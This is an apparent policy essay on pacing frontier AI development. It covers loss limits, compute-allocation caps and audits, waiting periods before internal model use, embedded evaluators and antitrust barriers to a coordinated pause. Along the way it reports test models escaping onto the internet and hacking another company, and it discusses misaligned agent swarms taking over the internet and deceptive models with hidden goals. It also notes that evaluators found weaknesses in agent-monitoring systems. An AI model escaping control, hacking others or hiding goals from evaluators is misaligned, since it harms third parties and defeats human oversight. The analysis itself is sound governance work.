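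Suppose developers hold the loss at 0.70 for a year while their research continues at its 2026 pace. By the end they would know how to lower it by a further 0.156, almost as much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and its unreleased model of November 2026. They could make the whole reduction in their next training run, which might take three or four months if outside estimates quoted by gw are right. If the limit also halved the pace of research, because nobody could test new methods at full scale, the reduction would be about 0.078.

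If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, the company's recent loss curve is a small example of this effect, even though no agreement had held the company back. After hardly changing for two years, the loss would have fallen unusually steeply.

An overhang also makes an agreement harder to enforce as time passes. A developer that breaks the limit after a month has little saved-up progress, but one that breaks it after a year may be able to leap ahead. In the payoffs for developers A and B, a head start worth two points was enough to give secret racing the same payoff as honesty, even if the other side always found out. The same problem arises in Gan's model, where chips accumulate during a pause.

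Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If a company moves chips from capabilities research to safety, it can move them back later. If it delays using a new model, it still has the model ready when the delay ends. Pachocki's limit would create a somewhat smaller overhang than a limit on overall ability, because developers could keep using post-training improvements as they found them.

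Larsen and colleagues therefore do not consider overhang a decisive objection. Overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. A year's delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to develop better monitoring, even if capabilities then caught up in four months. The sudden catch-up might also never happen if the parties lifted the limit gradually or kept it in place.

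Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would be good even as it stands if a reasonable third party oversaw it, though they prefer other ways of pacing AI. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, after which the parties could amend the rules. They also think a first standard for pacing would probably make it easier to add limits on post-training later. They consider it less likely that companies would treat a limit on pretraining as all the restraint they need, which could make later limits harder to add.

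They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods. That would shrink the overhang, but an idea would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run. Stein-Perlman, who also worried about accumulating methods, preferred limiting the computing power developers use for research.

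## Caps on research computing and waiting periods

Two proposals from November 2026 would directly restrict the search for better training methods, unlike limits on the model itself. One would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into capabilities research, work meant to make future models more able. The other would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

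### Recording what every chip does

Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that had analysed Pachocki's limit on loss. Their four-step plan relies on "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company regularly publishes how it uses its computing and an outside auditor checks the figures.

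1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also points to its code and data, and to any AI agent that started it. The entry for a customer's request includes the model that answered and whether the exchange later went into training.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They convert hours on different chips into a common unit, so that 1,000 hours on a chip three times as powerful as the standard one count as 3,000. They also estimate how much equipment was idle.
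3. The company publishes the resulting allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

Deciding which jobs count toward the cap is probably the hardest part. Dean and Larsen count anything that helps capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments with new methods, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to support any of these. Other research is exempt only if it does very little for capabilities. They admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains through exempt work.

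A broad definition gives developers fewer excuses, but it could discourage some useful safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules for counting compute should avoid penalising responsible risk management. Under the cap, work on a technique that made a model both more honest and more useful would compete with pure capabilities research for the same allowance.

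Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company had labelled as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for a single disclosure but close to 100% over a year of disclosures. The sample would help only if the descriptions were accurate and somebody recognised the capabilities work in them.

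A company could also leave work out of the log or do it on someone else's computers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up or alter their jobs to avoid regulation. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer with its own data centres is its own provider, and an auditor would have to rely on records that the developer controls.

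Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have a strong incentive to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure assumes that companies accept the extra measures, and it comes from reasoning about how an audit could work, since no one has measured the error rate. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might actually be using 21%, or 40% more than it reported.

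Dean and Larsen also want to deter false reports. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial statements or another channel with real legal liability. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check their own companies thoroughly to make sure the disclosures were true. But executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them.

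### Where the computing would go

A blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the plan with a company's disclosures before and after it moved computing away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities research** | 64% | 19% |
| **Serving customers, with the results also used for training** | 2% | 1% |
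| **Serving customers only** | 19% | 51% |
| **Other research, such as safety** | 4% | 11% |
| **Classifiers that watch for misuse** | 4% | 11% |
| **Idle** | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. The company would have to cut it by another five percentage points to meet a 15% cap.

The company moves 46 percentage points of its computing out of research, and 32 of those go to customers. Because companies can sell this computing, the plan is cheaper for them than a halt. If the extra sales raised the value of both stopping from 6 to 7 in the payoffs for developers A and B, inspectors would have to catch only half of all cheats to deter cheating, instead of two thirds. But companies presumably devote so much computing to research because they expect it to earn more in the end, so the extra sales would make up only part of the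 loss.

Economists have also asked whether safety research should get its extra computing from capabilities research or from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing among all three. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another, compared with going at full speed. The best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

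This is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because Gan's regulator also sets a deadline for every capability milestone. Those deadlines rule out long delays, so the model can't show what a long delay would achieve.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published a partial disclosure of this kind in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included the division of the company's research computing during one week in July. About 6% went to safety research, or about 12% if only research done by AI counts, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic considered these estimates conservative because they left out work that improved both safety and capabilities, and the computing used by its safety classifiers. It also noted that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

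Larsen and Dean's example is similar. Before the change, the company uses 68% of its computing for research. Non-capabilities research uses 4% of the company's computing, or about 6% of the research total. After the change, its share of research computing rises to 11/30, or 37%.

But Anthropic's figures can't be used to tell whether it would meet a 15% cap, because they give safety's share of research computing, not research's share of all computing. Safety could make up 6% of research computing whether research used 20% or 90% of a company's chips. The figures also cover a single week, which may be unrepresentative, and METR never got to check the split.

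Anthropic seems to think computing power would be a good basis for an agreement. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). The company also discussed reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

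A percentage would also reveal less about a company's methods and progress than the forecasts and other evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

### How much a cap might slow progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement so rapid that AI soon far surpasses people. The estimate holds only if the cap starts on time and companies obey it. It also depends on how much AI progress relies on computing, which is disputed.

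One way to see how this matters is a formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which comes from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 15%, which leaves 23% of the original amount. If its people and AI agents can do as much work as before, progress continues at about half its former speed (0.23^0.45). But AI agents also run on research computing. If the cut reduced total labour in the same proportion, progress would fall to 23% of its former speed.

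By the same formula, a moderately accurate audit could be good enough. A company that secretly used 21% instead of 15% would progress about 16% faster with the same labour. Without a cap, at 66%, it would progress nearly twice as fast as at 15%. An audit with an error of six percentage points would therefore remove most of the reward for cheating, though it would not stop all of it.

Research computing limited to a fixed share of a company's total would still grow as the total grew. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the company's computing grew fourfold a year, 15% of its total after about 13 months would equal 66% of its total at the start, so the limit would set research computing back by that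 long. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, though the calculation ignores any feedback from AI that speeds up research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. In that model, a single cut would delay progress but not permanently slow it. To reduce annual growth in research computing from fourfold to twofold, the parties would have to halve the permitted share every year, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. The model's assumptions, which the paper acknowledges are contestable, rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

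Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

Rivals might also disagree about capping the share of computing each can use for capabilities research, because such a cap preserves the leader's advantage. If A has three times as much computing as B and both use 15% for this research, A still has three times as much for it. B might ask for a larger share, and A would have reason to refuse.

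The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favours a conditional version in which companies would have incentives to move computing and staff only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. This would avoid slowing companies down too early, but the parties would have to agree on when a company had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic and METR have found difficult even for one company.

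### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei prefers to restrict what companies do with new models. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law for frontier developers that included a waiting period. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

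Amodei reasons that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which limits the speed of the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

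Anthropic committed to its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the delay could no longer affect the price of its initial offering.

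A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a legally required waiting period might work. The developer would file a hash of a new model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the model's weights change. For a set number of days, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a particular model early.

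An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a company is using the same model it filed two months earlier, without seeing the model. The hash does not show whether the company is also running a model it never filed.

The word "significantly" in Amodei's proposal could let a developer avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. annawang would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so ten small improvements would count as one large one. The developer and auditor would still need to test how much more capable a model had become, so the problems with capability tests would remain.

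In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposed replacing the fixed wait with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models in their research. Outsiders could then at least see the most capable model a company was allowed to use. But a company that wanted to use a new model would have a reason to release it sooner, even if it was dangerous.

### How much a wait slows each generation

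How much a wait matters depends on the time between generations and on how much research a company can do while it waits. Suppose a developer wants to build four generations, and takes 120 days to build each one with the help of the one before. This takes 480 days if the developer never has to wait. Under a waiting period, it has to wait after each of the first three generations. The table shows the total time if research stops during each wait, and if it continues with the older model at 80% of the speed. The speeds and the 120-day cycle are assumptions, not measurements of any company.

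| Wait | Research stops during the wait | Research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 480 days | 480 days |
| **14 days** | 522 days | 488 days |
| **60 days** | 660 days | 516 days |
| **90 days** | 750 days | 534 days |

In the right-hand column, a 90-day wait delays each generation by only 18 days because the older model does most of the same work. The delay would be longer if each generation were much better at research than the last.

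If AI shortened the cycle, a fixed wait would also have a stronger effect, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. With 30 days between generations, a 14-day wait could make each cycle up to 47% longer, and under a 60-day wait researchers would always be using a model about two generations old.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects. The estimates are medians, and Lifland stressed that those for the 60 to 90 days are very uncertain.

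| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In this calculation, the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland called a generous assumption. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic's experiment becomes a rule that developers follow throughout the period of rapid progress.

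*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because both analyses use the same model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and Gould and Bostock concluded that these waits would not add that much time.

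Anthropic's six-week training delay appears to do even less. Lifland calculated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thought this was a slight underestimate. The company can keep improving its methods during the six weeks and apply all the improvements when training begins, which creates a small overhang. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to fix security problems it would otherwise have put off.

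Häggström considered Anthropic's 14-day wait trivial, likening it to a car slowing from 90 km/h to 85. The 120-day cycle gives a similar result, with the car slowing to about 81 km/h if research stopped during the wait and about 88 km/h if it continued at 80% speed. Under the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would slow it to between 51 and 78 km/h.

Amodei described Anthropic's measures as "first steps" that he hopes to formalise over time. Lifland judged the 14-day commitment less harshly than Häggström did, calling it non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. A company that has never kept a new model from its own researchers may well find problems with the rule that are easier to solve during a 14-day wait than a 90-day one. But rivals can learn little from such a small concession about whether Anthropic would accept a larger one.

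### Caps or waits

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than move computing away from research, mostly as part of a system that requires companies to assess a model's risks. In their forum reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) consider caps on research computing about as good as restrictions on internal use, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds.

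Restricting internal use acts on the feedback that makes recursive self-improvement dangerous. If a new model is deceptive or has hidden goals, a waiting period gives evaluators a chance to find out before it can influence its successors. A cap doesn't provide this protection, because a company could stay below 15% and still let an untested model run all its capabilities research.

A rule that allows only safety testing also reduces the need to separate capabilities research from other work. A company has to classify every research job under a cap, but under annawang's version of the wait it only has to show that a particular model was tested and not otherwise used.

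Caps slow research as soon as they take effect, whereas a waiting period has no effect until the company has another model ready. Caps also restrict research that doesn't depend on the newest model, and Tadepalli argues that this research matters a great deal. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more computing for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli put AI's own share below half and concluded that this favours limits on research computing.

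The argument is weaker than it looks as a reason to prefer caps. If Anthropic bought more computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, a waiting period that reduced the AI's help would also reduce Anthropic's reason to buy more. Tadepalli's calculation is also based on how much Anthropic had an incentive to expand, which may differ from how much it did expand.

Another disagreement is whether restrictions should depend on evidence of danger. Amodei wants governments to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements about individual models. A cap that always applies needs no such judgement. If restrictions depend on an assessment, one company may have to slow down while another does not, or the same company may have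 to slow down one week and not the next. A waiting period can also be unconditional, as Anthropic's 14 days are, so this argument counts more against Hubinger's use of the restriction than against waiting itself.

A waiting period would also require compute records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that an auditor would need them to confirm that none of a company's internal jobs were running a restricted model. The auditor would also have to check that the company was not getting research help from a model it had already sold to customers, or from a rival's model. A company could also use the new model on computers the auditor did not know about, so the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing, as it would under the cap.

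A waiting period may need more accurate records than a cap. Suppose an auditor could miss 6% of a company's computing. A company with a million chips could then run a forbidden model on 60,000 of them, which might be enough to give its researchers most of the help they wanted. Under a 15% cap, the same 60,000 chips would only add to the 150,000 that the company could legally use for capabilities research.

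Lifland and Dean would prefer to combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap would slow research immediately and the waiting period would have longer-lasting benefits. They think the difference between the two policies is small enough that, if one is much more feasible politically, people should push for that one. At the moment that is probably the waiting period, since the head of a leading developer has proposed making it law and his company has adopted a short version.

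## Attempts by American companies to slow down together

By early December 2026, American developers had announced no joint limit on how fast they build AI, such as a compute cap or a waiting period. Yet for six months, leaders of several of these companies had said publicly that the industry should slow down, or at least be able to. Most of the companies' promises were to let outsiders examine their safety practices.

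### From a conditional offer to an accord

In June, Anthropic offered to slow or pause if its rivals did the same, but its conditions were demanding. As Felstead quotes them, several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI could not have taken up the offer alone, because a pause would have needed at least one foreign developer too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposed requiring frontier developers by law to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

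In July OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, CNN reported. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 soon afterwards. The public list shows that 533 of the first signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

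The signatories asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, but none of them promised to slow anything. Fortune described these as tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. CNN described the letter as urging the government to slow AI down, which is more than the signatories requested.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. He told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that it was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. The company's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more cautious. OpenAI said it believed the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work.

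On 12 September, Amodei argued that the time had come. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the July break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

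1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step was something a company could do alone. It was also the only one that did not limit development.

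On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later reports list under its parent, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor safety, adopt technical controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The promises had no dates and were only "morally binding", a phrase from the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

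The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a date.

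Three days before that announcement, Amodei had outlined a law that would go much further. Under its five principles, developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could speed up its own improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development. The waiting period for new models is part of this outline. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a few milder measures, including its 14-day wait.

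### What embedded evaluators could tell a rival

Amodei called embedding evaluators in companies the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development. He wanted them to check whether a company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot tell how many researchers or chips the company has assigned to the next one.

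METR was the first to get this kind of access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it did, but also to be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations.

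In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR fails that test. Gyges notes that METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

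The bigger difference from banking is that a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges concludes that even a completely independent METR could not restrain Anthropic, and accuses Amodei of using the banking comparison to sabotage real regulation.

That accusation goes too far. Amodei asked governments in September to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and in November he included them in his proposed law, so he was not offering a voluntary arrangement as a substitute for a legal one. METR also later published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was that the company might already have crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up research. But Gyges is right about the present arrangement, because a rival has no assurance that METR will still be inside Anthropic when it has something worse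 to report.

METR is also very small. According to Gyges, it has about 35 staff, only some of whom evaluate models. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half people, so studying five frontier developers at once would take more than 12, at least a third of its staff. METR could grow, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

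A large and fully independent team could probably confirm that a company had left a new model unused for 14 days, because the company's computers would have a record of every job, but even that team could not certify that the model was safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She proposes that outside investigators start by producing and publishing evidence, so that companies and independent scientists can work out what the standards should be.

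Publishing the evidence would especially help rivals. Cotra found that researchers at AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. But publishing conflicts with the secrecy that led Anthropic to redact much of METR's best evidence. The conflict would be smaller if the companies had agreed on a definite limit, because an evaluator would only have to report whether each company had kept to it.

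Competitors would find such reports easier to compare if the same evaluator worked inside all of them. METR has made a start. It spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October 2026 it did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It found new weaknesses at both. But an evaluator inside several companies would know secrets from all of them, making it an attractive target for spies. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

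The auditors that companies must hire by the end of December may know much less than METR. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on an audit that leaves out its most serious risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules. Her point still matters for an agreement, because OpenAI learns almost nothing from hearing that Google has hired an auditor unless it knows what that auditor may look at.

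### The antitrust obstacle

Even if the verification worked and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were ready to sign a pause, their lawyers might advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A court might well see a pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

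Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for customers. A judge might be more sympathetic to companies trying to prevent a catastrophe, particularly as most of the victims would never have been their customers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could owe customers three times their losses.

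The antitrust risk depends on how the companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. The paper described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests how antitrust law might treat each.

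| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Collective agreement** | A promise to one another | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| **Shared auditor** | A contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
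| **Legal requirement** | A statute | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Unfortunately, the legally safest private agreement is also the weakest. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would help an agreement survive a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

The legal risk of signing an agreement to stop could prevent a pause. Developers A and B each get 6 if both stop and 4 if both race. If the risk lowers each signer's payoff by more than 2 on average, both do better by racing, however good the inspectors are. The risk gives a company a reason not to sign, but it does not make cheating more attractive to a company that has already signed, since that company may be liable for the agreement whether or not it keeps it.

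The companies' actions so far fall at the low-risk end of the table. Anthropic adopted its evaluators and waiting period alone, and the Accord's signatories promised to improve their oversight without promising to restrict what they build. Antitrust law may not be the main reason for this, since the companies also have commercial reasons to avoid limits. Other kinds of cooperation, such as joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, fall in between. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from those too.

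Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If the White House merely encouraged a pause, customers could still sue, as could state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement decisions. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue new guidelines on when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. This would reassure companies without making them immune. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would remove most of the problem. Felstead considered it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

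### Whether the commitments change the payoffs

A statute could also punish a developer that raced. Suppose a developer caught racing pays a fine worth *F* points, and the other side then races too. Secret racing is worse than honesty only if the detection rate *d* satisfies

*d* > 4/(6 + *F*).

With no fine, inspectors must catch two cheats in three, as before. A fine of 2 points lowers that to one in two, and a fine of 6 points to one in three. The Accord sets no fine, though a company that broke its promises to the president might suffer in other ways, such as losing government contracts or public trust.

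But the Accord sets no limit on development, so the signatories could keep every promise in it and still race as fast as they liked. A penalty for breaking it would give them a reason to hire auditors on time, but not to slow down. The table compares the main steps of these six months.

| Step | Limit on development | Outside check | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter, July** | None | None | None |
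| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September** | None | Access like an employee's, which Anthropic can withdraw | None |
| **White House Accord, September** | None | Auditors, with no rules on access or independence | None |
| **Anthropic's voluntary measures, November** | Short delays, for Anthropic alone | METR may be able to check them | None |
| **Amodei's proposed law, November** | Yes, for all frontier developers | Audits and embedded evaluators | Depends on what Congress passes |

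Embedded evaluators come closest to changing the game, because they could raise *d*. But they have no violations to detect until the companies agree on a limit. For now, they are useful because the companies could adopt a limit later without first taking months to arrange access.

The other steps mostly signal intent. Such signals do not help by themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can in a stag hunt. If B's chief executive publicly supports pacing, A might think B is more likely to stop. This should not change A's mind much, because B can go back on its word, as participants in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did when they broke their pledges.

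Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. They did so without an agreement, which suggests that a developer does not always lose by slowing down alone. But a company whose models break into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop and fix them, so these slowdowns don't show that it would give up a lead to protect everyone else, as a pause would require.

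Amodei thinks competition can reward caution. In what he calls a race to the top, a company adopts a good practice, attracts better staff and customers as a result, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. The Accord might be another example, since six companies promised outside scrutiny 17 days after Anthropic did, but the White House and the July break-in could also explain their promise.

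This mechanism probably works better for practices that require small sacrifices than for those that require large ones. In the payoffs for A and B, a developer gives up 4 points by stopping, whatever its rival does, so caution would have to win it staff and customers worth more than 4 points. Letting in six evaluators might mean giving up far less than that, and a long delay in research far more. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading makes the whole field move faster. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace while he was calling for everyone to slow down.

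### Self-regulation, self-interest and stopping altogether

Amodei's second step needs a government willing to help companies restrain themselves, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September meeting's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball likewise concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The December deadlines are a small move away from this, since officials are now at least asking for specific things by set dates.

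Gyges objects to letting AI companies police themselves at all. Societies allow this mostly in entertainment, where film studios and video game makers run their own age ratings because government control would threaten free speech. Unlike those industries, AI companies regularly warn that their products could endanger human survival. Amodei might reply that he is also asking for a law, and that a company can take voluntary steps while it waits for one. But politicians may treat those steps as a reason not to pass it.

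Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in second place could worry that this would keep it there. Courts distrust agreements between competitors for much the same reason. Felstead favours making room for a pause but thinks this distrust is well founded, and wants any exemption to be too narrow for companies to use as cover for ordinary collusion.

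Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check that, so the design of a limit could do more to reassure them. A cap on each company's share of computing preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a waiting period holds back whoever has the newest model and gives the others time to catch up. A follower should be less suspicious of a leader that proposes a waiting period, as Amodei has.

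People who want development to stop completely think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström's analogy of a car near a precipice is one version of this complaint. Amodei rejected a stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

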